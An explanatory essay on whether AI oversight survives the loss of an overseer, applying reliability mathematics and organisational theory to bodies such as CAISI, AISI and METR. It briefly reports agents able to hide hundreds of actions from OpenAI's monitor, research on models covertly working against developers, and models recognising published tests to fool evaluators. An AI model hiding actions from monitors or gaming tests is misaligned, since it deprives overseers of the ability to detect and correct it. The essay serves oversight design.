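# Redundancy and substitutability of actors in AI oversight

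## Oversight functions, the bodies that perform them, and what removal means

AI oversight is the work of finding out what AI systems and their developers do, making it known and correcting what goes wrong. A few government institutes, private evaluators, regulators and public databases share this work with the developers, and any of them can lose its funding, access or freedom to publish. In June 2026, for example, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government unit for testing AI models before release, to stop publishing its assessments. The center kept testing models internally, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

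So CAISI survived, but one of its jobs stopped. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had replaced the name "AI Safety Institute" with CAISI, yet the body's primary role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. A list of organisations therefore doesn't reliably show whether oversight continues, so we need separate terms for the task and whoever does it. An *oversight function* is a task that oversight requires, such as testing a model or receiving incident reports. An *actor* is an organisation (or, with whistleblowers, a person) that performs a function in whole or in part.

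Oversight in this sense differs from control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for detection, remediation and incentives for future prevention. An outside check on whether a filter blocks dangerous answers is therefore oversight, while the filter itself is control. They count red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as oversight because someone must still apply a control to fix those faults.

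### Six functions and who performs them

Developers test models before release, as do outsiders to whom they give access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to the most advanced models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. In the US, CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a role in the federal framework for such tests, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Private evaluators also do some of the testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators.

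After release, monitoring shifts towards the developers and the companies that deploy their models, since they hold the operational data. Major regulations and standards typically give them primary responsibility, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Outsiders monitor what they can access. Gray Swan, a startup, funds its own public tracker, which scores models on 17 indicators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects publicly shared transcripts in which AI systems deceive people or misbehave in other ways. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) credits the centre with documenting hundreds of incidents, but still finds a large gap between what evaluators learn in the laboratory and what anyone knows about systems in use.

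Incident reports go to developers, to regulators where a law provides for it, and to public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which rely heavily on press coverage. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The developer usually carries out the investigation. The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate after an incident, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement that providers of AI systems report the result. Outsiders investigate by invitation. In July and August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. The flaws they found included a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according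 to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Publishing involves a wider range of actors than any other oversight function. AISI, METR and the developers all publish assessments, and whistleblowers and journalists supply some of what official publishers leave out. For example, the order to CAISI became known through unnamed insiders and a newspaper. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, used a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit to obtain 132 pages of records on the undisclosed federal framework for evaluating models. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stresses that the records reveal only a small part of the framework.

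Few actors can compel a correction. Developers can change or withdraw their own models, but government institutes like the AISIs cannot order a pause or impose a sanction, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, so the power to compel lies with regulators and courts. Under the AI Act, national authorities are responsible for responding to serious incidents in high-risk systems, for instance by ordering a market recall, while the European Commission has discretion over general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In the United States, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general described as a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A country may therefore have a dozen overseers that publish and only one that can act on what they publish, so overseers have to be counted separately for each function.

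### Removal and its outcomes

*Removal* is any event after which an actor no longer performs a function. A government can abolish a body, cut its budget or forbid it to publish. A developer can withdraw access. A body can also lose key staff. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The administration had fired the center's director in April, within days of hiring him, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Capture is harder to see from outside because a captured body still tests and publishes, but the companies it watches, or the politicians above it, shape what it reports. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House's closer control of CAISSI could alter or mute its findings, while others quoted expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps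 funding.

When an actor is removed, the oversight function it performed can have one of four outcomes. It can continue without interruption because another actor already performs it or takes over at once. It can resume after a *gap*, the time between the removal and a substitute taking over. It can continue in a weaker form, with less access, skill or authority, or it can lapse.

Gaps in oversight can be long even when a willing substitute exists. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which it tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A successor starting from nothing might need about as long to build an equivalent. Published tools shorten the wait. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats Inspect, AISI's open-source testing platform, as a partial safeguard because it would outlast changes at the institute,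 though tools offer limited protection without any authority to act on the results.

Which of the four outcomes an observer records depends on how narrowly they define the function. In November 2026, CAISSI was still not publishing, so the publication of US government assessments had lapsed. But the publication of outside assessments of American models continued, because AISI and METR carried on with different tests and on different terms. Both descriptions are accurate, so the claim that "oversight survived" means little unless it specifies the function.

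### Redundancy, substitutability and shared dependencies

*Redundancy* exists when more than one actor performs the same function at the same time. *Substitutability* is the degree to which another actor could take over a function if the actor performing it were removed, given the substitute's powers, access, skill and money. Either can exist without the other. Two evaluators may both test a model today although neither has the staff to take over the other's work, and a university laboratory that tests nothing now might be able to start within weeks.

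In a *concentrated design*, one actor performs a function alone. That actor is a *single point of failure*, an actor or input whose loss alone stops a function. An input can be a single point of failure because several actors may depend on it. Such a *shared dependency* can be money from one funder, but in AI oversight the clearest example is access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only black-box access, which lets them query a model and read its answers but not inspect its workings. They also depend on the companies' goodwill for that access and sometimes for funding. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and if it ended the programme, all four would lose access at the same time. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several actors at once from one cause. An arrangement shows *graceful degradation*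 if losing a part reduces its performance but does not make it fail completely.

Overseers also make two kinds of error. They may fail to report a real problem (a *miss*) or report a problem that does not exist (a *false alarm*). A second overseer may catch problems the first missed but also add false alarms, so adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight.

### Four types of redundancy

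"Redundancy" covers several structures that behave differently when an agent is lost. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a study of military planning, Blanken and Lepore (2012) classify these structures by two features. The first is whether agents with the same task are identical or differ in attributes and methods. The second is whether the principal, the party that sets the task, uses everything the agents produce or only the best result. Combining the two gives four types, which carry over to AI oversight as follows.

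| Type | Agents | Output used | Military example | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Identical | Only the best | Parallel routes in a communications network | Two institutes run the same published test on the same model, and one sound result is enough |
| Expanded capacity | Identical | All | US armored divisions in the Second World War, which grew from 5 to 16 | Two teams run the same test on different models |
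| Portfolio diversification | Different | All | German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns against Allied bombers | OpenAI's four assessors examine different parts of its safety work |
| Mission overlap | Different | Only the best | US nuclear bombers, submarine missiles and land-based missiles | A developer, a whistleblower or a journalist can each bring the same incident to light |

OpenAI's assessors are harder to classify than the rest. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire analyses models during training. METR examines alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce looks for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Blanken and Lepore require identical tasks for redundancy, and these four share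 a task only if it is defined as broadly as assessing OpenAI's safety controls. Under a narrower definition, none of them is redundant, so if Apollo left, nobody would be doing its part.

The effect of removing an actor depends on the type of redundancy. Under true redundancy or mission overlap, one remaining actor may be enough. Under expanded capacity, the remaining actors continue but cover fewer models, and under portfolio diversification a whole method can disappear. Identical actors are also prone to fail together. In Blanken and Lepore's example of a mixed force, winter weather grounds aircraft while tanks keep fighting, and a spring thaw stops the tanks while aircraft fly. Two institutes that run the same published test lack this protection, because a model that recognises the test can fool both.

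Duplication can be wasteful, which Blanken and Lepore trace to agencies that want bigger budgets and to outside interests that profit from the spending. They cite the nearly identical Thor and Jupiter missile programmes, which the US Air Force and Army ran side by side in the 1950s. They find duplication useful where failures are independent. It can also help a principal who cannot judge one agency's work directly but can compare it with a rival's. Oversight work in AI is often hard to judge directly, because a clean test result may mean either that the model is safe or that the test is weak.

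### Why a shared title does not make a substitute

An international network of government evaluation institutes has ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes differ considerably, though they look interchangeable on paper. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped only the Japanese, British and American institutes as similar, and even these three differ greatly. Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Associated Press puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer also reports that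 the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence than the budgets, because CAISI may pass on findings that the developers do not publish.

Access and the right to publish can matter more than size. New York's new testing center draws on more than 80 scientists, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it could not take over tests of unreleased models. METR's terms differ between companies. At Anthropic, it publishes its own assessments. The company has given up its right to block them and may ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact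 sensitive information and bar them from disclosing the redactions. OpenAI's November agreements go further, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so if METR lost its place at Anthropic, SecureBio could continue some tests but could not replace METR as an independent publisher.

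### Direct research is thin

Almost nobody has studied directly whether AI oversight survives the loss of an actor. The closest work is Rost's, which rates six governance arrangements on redundancy, graceful degradation and resistance to single points of failure, among other things. AISI is rated "strained" because nothing would replace it if it failed or lost political support. The EU AI Act is rated "adequate" because its many national authorities might compensate for one another, although most of them do not yet operate. The developers' voluntary commitments are rated "failing" because no external mechanism takes over when a company's internal safety governance breaks down. These are one analyst's judgements, using the analyst's own framework, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The ratings are also based more on how the institutions look than on what happened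 when one disappeared.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Probability theory lets us calculate how much a second watcher helps at a given degree of independence, but not how independent real institutes are. Experiments with duplicate watchers can isolate cause and effect, but their participants don't have to defend a budget or answer to a minister. Events since 2025 involve the actual bodies, but these events are few, the public often knows of them only through unnamed officials, and we can't observe what would have happened in the same months without the removal.

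Comparisons of incident databases measure how far their records overlap, but do not show that one database could take over another's work. Other fields have also lost monitoring bodies, and the consequences can be studied over a longer period, though the analogy with AI can fail in important respects. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, as Rost observes, whereas an AI evaluation can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Legal texts establish who may or must act after a loss, but not whether anyone is in place to do so. According to Rost, 14 of the EU's 27 member states had designated no national authority under the AI Act by the deadline.

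## How much a second overseer helps, by the mathematics of reliability

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the American political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication of work between offices, which reformers of government often treat as waste, could make public agencies reliable. He opened with a flight on which the pilot landed safely despite a damaged rudder because other features of the aircraft made up for the loss. Landau called the commercial airliner a very redundant system and attributed its reliability to that redundancy.

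Landau took the argument from mathematics. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) had asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produced. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* quotes Landau's conclusion that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its units. He adds that the cost may be manageable, because each added unit divides the chance of failure again.

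Landau also argued that redundancy helps people detect errors. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, he wrote that with the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error, because there would be nothing to compare the result with. A clean result from a single AI institute is therefore ambiguous. If a second institute finds a danger, at least one of the two is wrong, though it takes a third opinion or a closer look to work out which.

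### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n

Engineers calculate the reliability of a system from the way its parts combine. Parts are in *series* when the system works only if all of them work. If the parts fail independently and part i works with probability pᵢ, the system works with probability

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, therefore succeeds only 36.6% of the time, as Acquisition Talk calculates.

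Parts are in *parallel* when one working part is enough. The system then fails only if every part fails. Writing qᵢ for the probability that part i fails, the probability of total failure is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A *k-out-of-n* system works if at least k of its n parts work. When all the parts have the same probability p of working, the system works with probability

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

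where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. A series system is the case k = n, and a parallel system is the case k = 1.

Suppose three evaluators test the same AI model, and each would miss a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2 (the numbers in this example are invented). If their errors are independent and any one of them can raise the alarm, all three miss the flaw with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Together they would miss one flaw in 125, compared with one in five for a single evaluator.

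Finding a flaw is only the first step, however. Someone must also make the finding known, and a body with the power to act must order a correction. If each of those two steps succeeds 90% of the time, a single evaluator leads to a correction in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65% of cases. Three evaluators raise that to 80%, but even a hundred could not raise it above 81%, because the other two steps still have no backup. After the third evaluator, money would do more good almost anywhere else in the process.

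Von Neumann found the same limit in his machines. If a single final part delivers the answer, the answer can be no more reliable than that part. If the part that takes the majority vote errs at least one time in six, the result gets closer to a coin toss with repeated rounds of voting. He avoided the limit by carrying every message on a large bundle of lines, so that no single part delivered the result. The equivalent in oversight would be several bodies that can each order a correction.

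### Shared causes and the beta factor

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and engineers have learned not to assume that they are. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a warning of it as an instrument fault. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both received a number too large for them to handle.

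The *beta-factor model* is the commonest way to put such shared causes into the calculation. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, splits the failure rate λ of each part into an independent portion and a portion due to common causes:

λ = λ_I + λ_C, and β = λ_C / λ

Beta is the fraction of a part's failures caused by something that makes all the parts fail at once. If a tenth of each evaluator's misses are of this kind, then 0.02 of its 0.2 probability of a miss comes from shared causes and 0.18 from causes specific to that evaluator. The probability that all three miss the flaw is about 0.02 + 0.18³ = 0.026, more than three times the figure for independent evaluators.

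The table extends the example to other numbers of evaluators. It also includes false alarms, assuming each evaluator independently objects to 5% of safe AI models.

| Evaluators | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if a tenth is shared | At least one objects to a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 18.5% |
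| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

A fourth evaluator lowers the joint miss rate by only half a percentage point, because it can reduce only the independent part, which is already down to 0.6%. The shared 2% remains however many evaluators are added. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures in engineered systems and that having more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Reducing the shared causes works better. If the three evaluators halved the shared part of their misses and changed nothing else, they would jointly miss 1.6% of flaws, which is less than the 2% that even an unlimited number of evaluators would miss otherwise.

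Nobody has measured beta for AI evaluators, and it may be higher than a tenth. A tenth is the top of the range that Rausand gives for sensors under IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard whose checklist of about 40 questions yields a beta between 1% and 10%. He advises analysts to look for similarities between parts, such as the same design, procedures, staff or environment. AI evaluators can share many of these, since they may run the same published tests through the same restricted access. If half of the misses were shared, two evaluators would jointly miss 11% of flaws and three would miss 10.1%, so the third would add very little.

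In his lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes external events that hit several systems at once, such as earthquakes, from dependence on shared equipment, such as two systems fed by one electrical supply. AI evaluators similarly share a dependence on a developer's permission to test.

The beta-factor model treats partial failures crudely. It assumes that a cause of failure strikes either one part or all of them, but a budget cut in one country might stop two evaluators out of three. An overseer can also belong to several groups that share a cause of failure. A government institute, for example, may share access terms with private evaluators and a budget process with other public agencies. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method for software components that belong to several such groups, but notes that the operating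 data these models need are often lacking. Such data are even scarcer for oversight bodies.

Engineers reduce shared failures mainly by making the parts different. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect the others. Jones (2015) concludes that reliable life support in space could need three to five different kinds of system, because typical levels of common-cause failure cancel the benefit of having more than two identical ones. In AI oversight, a laboratory that queries a finished AI model, an auditor who reads the training records and a channel for whistleblowers differ in a similar way. Downer points out that different designs are still not fully independent, because the same conditions can cause problems for more than one of them.

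### False alarms and Heimann's two errors

Extra evaluators help, but they also add false alarms. If each independently objects to 5% of safe AI models, the chance that at least one of three evaluators objects to a given safe model is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

A voting rule reduces false alarms but lets more flaws through. If at least two of the three evaluators must agree before an alarm counts, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.7%. But the group then misses a flaw whenever at least two evaluators miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 0.104, so misses rise from 0.8% to about 10%. If all three had to agree, false alarms would be nearly eliminated, but the group would miss 49% of dangerous flaws, compared with 20% for a single evaluator.

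Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous flaws are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one AI model in 20 has such a flaw. Under "any one may object", only 27% of alarms would be real, and a regulator might soon start ignoring them. Under "two of three must agree", 87% would be real. Yet "any one may object" still does less harm overall if a miss is more than about 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe for a flaw that could help someone build a biological weapon, but less so for one that makes a chatbot sometimes rude.

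The gap between the two rules is smaller when some misses have a shared cause. If a tenth of misses are shared, the miss rate rises from 0.8% to 2.6% when any one overseer may object, but only from 10.4% to 10.6% under the voting rule.

The political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) put this trade-off at the centre of organisational design in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*. He examined how far NASA's organisation caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He extended Landau's work on redundancy to cover both type I errors (wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis) and type II errors (wrongly retaining a false one), then used the theory to study NASA's administrative behaviour before and after the accident. Launching an unfit shuttle and holding back a fit one are both failures of reliability, and a reform that makes one rarer can make the other more common.

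If three offices must all approve a launch, they are in series for launching and in parallel for stopping, since any one of them can prevent it. If one approval is enough, they are in parallel for launching and in series for stopping, since all three must refuse to prevent it. Advice to add redundancy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which action should be hard to block. An AI regulator faces the same choice when it decides whether one evaluator's objection delays a release or several must agree. It can also use both rules, so that a single objection triggers further tests but only an agreed finding blocks the release.

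A veto does little good if the office that holds it never learns of the problem. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board (CAIB) blamed the agency's culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. It found that barriers kept critical safety information from getting through and that an informal chain of command operated outside the agency's rules. In the formulas, a 0.2 chance of a miss may be accurate for the evaluator who runs the test but much too low for the office that votes.

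### Gaps, standby bodies and availability

The calculations above describe one test on one day. To describe a function that stops and later resumes, engineers use *availability*, the share of time during which the function is performed:

A = uptime / (uptime + gap)

If an overseer works for ten years before each removal and each gap lasts six months, availability is 10 / 10.5, or about 95%. It is 83% with a two-year gap and 99% with a one-month gap.

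A new body could plausibly take two years to set up, since it may need a law, a budget, staff, secure premises and agreements with developers. AISI's simulated test network alone took five months. A standby body that already had the mandate, staff and agreements might take over within a month. Jones's *Redundancy* analyses the engineering equivalent, in which one unit operates and the rest wait as spares.

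Spares can fail unnoticed while they wait. According to Downer, the US aviation regulator criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control in 1995 because it had a rarely used second slide that could break without any sign, leaving the aircraft one failure from disaster. A standby institute could similarly lose its specialists or security clearances in quiet years. If it had a 30% chance of being unfit when needed, and a replacement then took two years, the average gap would be almost eight months and availability about 94%, slightly worse than in the original example. Plant operators guard against this with regular tests, and Zio includes dedicated tests of the redundant parts after a failure. A standby evaluator could run one full evaluation each year for the same purpose.

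Someone must also decide that the first body has failed and call in the second. Downer notes that the mechanism for switching between redundant parts can itself be a single point of failure. A stopped machine is easy to recognise, but an institute that still runs tests and no longer publishes the results may not count as failed under any rule.

Two bodies that work at the same time avoid the handover. If each is available 95% of the time and their removals are independent, both are absent for about eight days in ten years. If a tenth of their absences have a shared cause, both are absent for about 24 days. This is the strongest argument for permanent overlap, but overlap means paying for two bodies even in years when one would have been enough.

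Availability is an average, so it can mislead when risk is uneven. If developers released a major AI model every two months, three would reach the public during a six-month gap, even though the function was available for 95% of the period.

### Where oversight bodies break the assumptions

All these formulas treat the chance of failure as a fixed property of each part. Von Neumann called his own version of this assumption unrealistic, and it is even less realistic for evaluators, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose that 80% of flaws are easy to find and each evaluator misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each evaluator misses 80% of them. Each evaluator's average miss rate is still 20%. But three evaluators now jointly miss about 10% of flaws instead of 0.8%, almost all of them hard ones, even though the evaluators share no staff, funder or method.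 Experiments can test whether real evaluators' errors overlap this much.

Many common-cause models also include the assumption that removing some parts leaves the failure probability of the others unchanged, as Rausand sets out. But when an institute closes, the others may take on its work. If three evaluators become two and the extra load raises each one's chance of a miss from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance that all of them miss rises from 0.8% to 9%, rather than to the 4% given by the simple formula. Engineers call it a cascading failure when the load from one failed part makes the next one fail.

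Parts can also fail in ways their designers did not expect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth pitched upwards because an accelerometer failed. The designers had provided a backup, but Downer explains that they had assumed a broken accelerometer would send no voltage. This one sent a high voltage, which confused the computer. A captured overseer fails in a similar way, since it keeps issuing reports. If one captured evaluator always votes "safe" under the "two of three" rule, both of the others must find the flaw, and the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 36%. If a government openly abolished the same evaluator, the regulator could change the rule so that an objection from either of the remaining two is enough, and the chance of a miss would be 4%.

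Adding parts can even make a system less safe, if one part's failure can destroy the whole. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, in which each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, it is about 3.9%, because the extra risk of an explosion outweighs the extra protection against losing every engine. Each additional evaluator with deep access to a developer's systems adds a similar risk, because it could leak confidential material and the developer could respond by shutting out every evaluator.

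Finally, when an overseer loses its funding or access, someone has decided to remove it and may gain from doing so, which isn't true of an engine failure. The removal may come just when the overseer's findings are most inconvenient, so a removal rate averaged over quiet years may be a poor guide. Overseers can also choose to work less carefully. If each of the three relaxed because the others were watching, and missed 40% of flaws instead of 20%, together they would miss 6.4%, which is eight times the original figure but still well below the 20% that one careful evaluator would miss.

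## How overseers behave when there are several of them

Overseers have their own aims, unlike the parts in a reliability formula, and they may compete or leave the work to each other. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor studied duplication between agencies in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book on public transport in three American urban areas. The book grew out of an earlier report, *Redundancy in Public Transit*.

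In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail agency ran overlapping services. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical faults and labour disputes. But the agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone. In Washington, D.C., one organisation ran both services. It did better than expected, largely because its technical design was conservative. But its managers apparently saw completing the railway as their mission, and they neglected the ageing buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

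In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies promoted rival designs for a new transit system. Their rivalry drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to consider them, and the final design was one nobody had imagined at the start. The rivalry also made the planning too personal, a problem Bendor thought rules of due process could reduce.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, but Washington's is a warning about merging AI oversight functions. If one agency both tested models and received incident reports, its leaders might come to regard testing as the real work. Incident reports would then go unread, and no other agency would handle them.

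### Agents with their own aims

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a game-theoretic model in which a principal, such as a minister, decides how many agents should handle a task. Unlike Bendor's agencies, which wanted passengers to arrive, these agents may have policy preferences opposed to the principal's. They choose which policy to pursue or how much effort to make. Ting notes that earlier work treated agents' actions as given, and so left out both competition and free-riding.

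He finds that redundancy can help the principal when her preferences differ from the agents'. Suppose a minister wants demanding tests of AI models, but the staff of the only testing institute think such tests are pointless. A second institute gives her another chance of getting them done.

Redundancy helps less if even one agent wants roughly what the principal wants. Such an agent has a reason to do the job well when it works alone, but can leave some of the effort to others when they share the job. If all the agents do this, several may achieve less than one would.

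Ting also finds that redundancy can be unnecessary if the principal can end an agent's jurisdiction, since the threat of losing the task may discipline the agent without a rival. But in his model, success means achieving the principal's goals. A government that would rather not hear about dangers can use the same threat to keep an institute quiet, and the administration that fired CAISI's director had that power. A second overseer that answers to someone else is then useful to the public, even if the government doesn't want one.

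Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when free-riding makes a larger team less reliable. Each of n team members independently watches a system for errors, and all of them suffer a punishment B if an error gets through. Member i chooses a probability qᵢ of missing an error. Being careful is costly, so the cost of effort, c(qᵢ), rises as qᵢ falls. If an error exists with probability p, each member minimises

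p × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × B + c(qᵢ)

When all members make the same choice q, this gives

p × qⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(q)

As a team grows, each member gains less from taking a little more care, because somebody else will probably catch the error anyway, so every member becomes less careful. The team as a whole gets better only if the elasticity of marginal cost is greater than 1, meaning that a 1% rise in q, a member's chance of missing an error, reduces the marginal cost of care by more than 1%.

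The table applies Cheng's condition to three invented cost curves. In each case p × B = 1, and a single watcher would miss 20% of errors.

| Cost of effort | Elasticity | One watcher misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free-riding | – | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.04 × (1/q − 1) | 2 | 20% | 11.7% | 8.9% |
| −0.2 × ln q | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.1 × ln q + 0.5 × (1 − q) | Below 1 | 20% | 43% | 50% |

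In the bottom row, each of the two watchers misses 65% of errors, so the pair catches fewer errors than one watcher working alone. This can happen even when both are diligent and honest.

But the result depends on the punishment being shared. If each watcher had to answer for its own misses regardless of what the others found, adding watchers would not weaken anyone's incentive. A regulator could apply this to AI evaluators by collecting each one's findings before it sees the others' and recording who missed what.

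### Sagan's guards

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Adding guards can add less security than expected, for three reasons. The first is *common-mode error*, also called common-cause failure. Any new guard might be working for terrorists, so hiring adds danger as well as protection. The second is *social shirking*, or free-riding, in which guards do less because they rely on one another. The third is *overcompensation*. Managers who feel well protected may take on riskier work and lose the extra safety.

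The designer Don Norman illustrated these problems in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, though one crash cannot show what fewer reviewers would have found. As an example of overcompensation, he says that drivers go faster once cars have seat belts. Similarly, an AI developer might cut its own testing after inviting in several outside evaluators.

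Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that dedicated workers bypass safety measures that stop them from working. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. Engineers who have to answer similar questions from five evaluators might look for shortcuts too.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance and added to Sagan's list. A site that expands quickly may overwork its guards, check recruits less thoroughly or hold down pay. Interviews suggested that all three were happening at some American nuclear plants. A rush to hire AI evaluators could have similar effects, because the field has few experienced people.

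But Bunn argued that all this is only a reason to think carefully about numbers, and that adding guards could still bring large benefits. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people to be present for every critical task. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, whereas one among 20 would probably matter little.

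Bunn also showed how much the results depend on the assumed strength of shirking. Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with cases where each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In another variant, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each addition up to the tenth multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated with the parallel formula.

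| Assumption | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% | 87% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 37% | 69% | 82% | 99% |

Bunn considered Sagan's subtractive version the less plausible, because many sites around the world use large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people do not expect effectiveness to collapse once there are more than a handful of guards. Theory alone cannot show which row is right, so he proposed gathering data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged. More than a decade later, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats, according to a panel transcript published by Stanford's centre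 for international security (CISAC, 2017).

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated site has 80% of the guard power it needs. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire guards to close it, which works if nothing else changes. When Ghaffarzadegan added infiltrators, whose chances improve as the force outgrows the managers' ability to control it, security at first rose and then fell. The managers responded by hiring more guards, which reduced security further.

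Shirking alone did not make the system backfire. In the simulation, a guard force 20% larger than normal has only 84% of the normal power, because each guard is 70% as effective. A force twice the normal size has 110% of the normal power, because each guard is 55% as effective. Managers could therefore still reach their target, but only by hiring far more people than the job should need, which left more openings for infiltrators. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but it led managers to open new risky facilities until the system was vulnerable to infiltration, no matter how weak the attackers had been at first.

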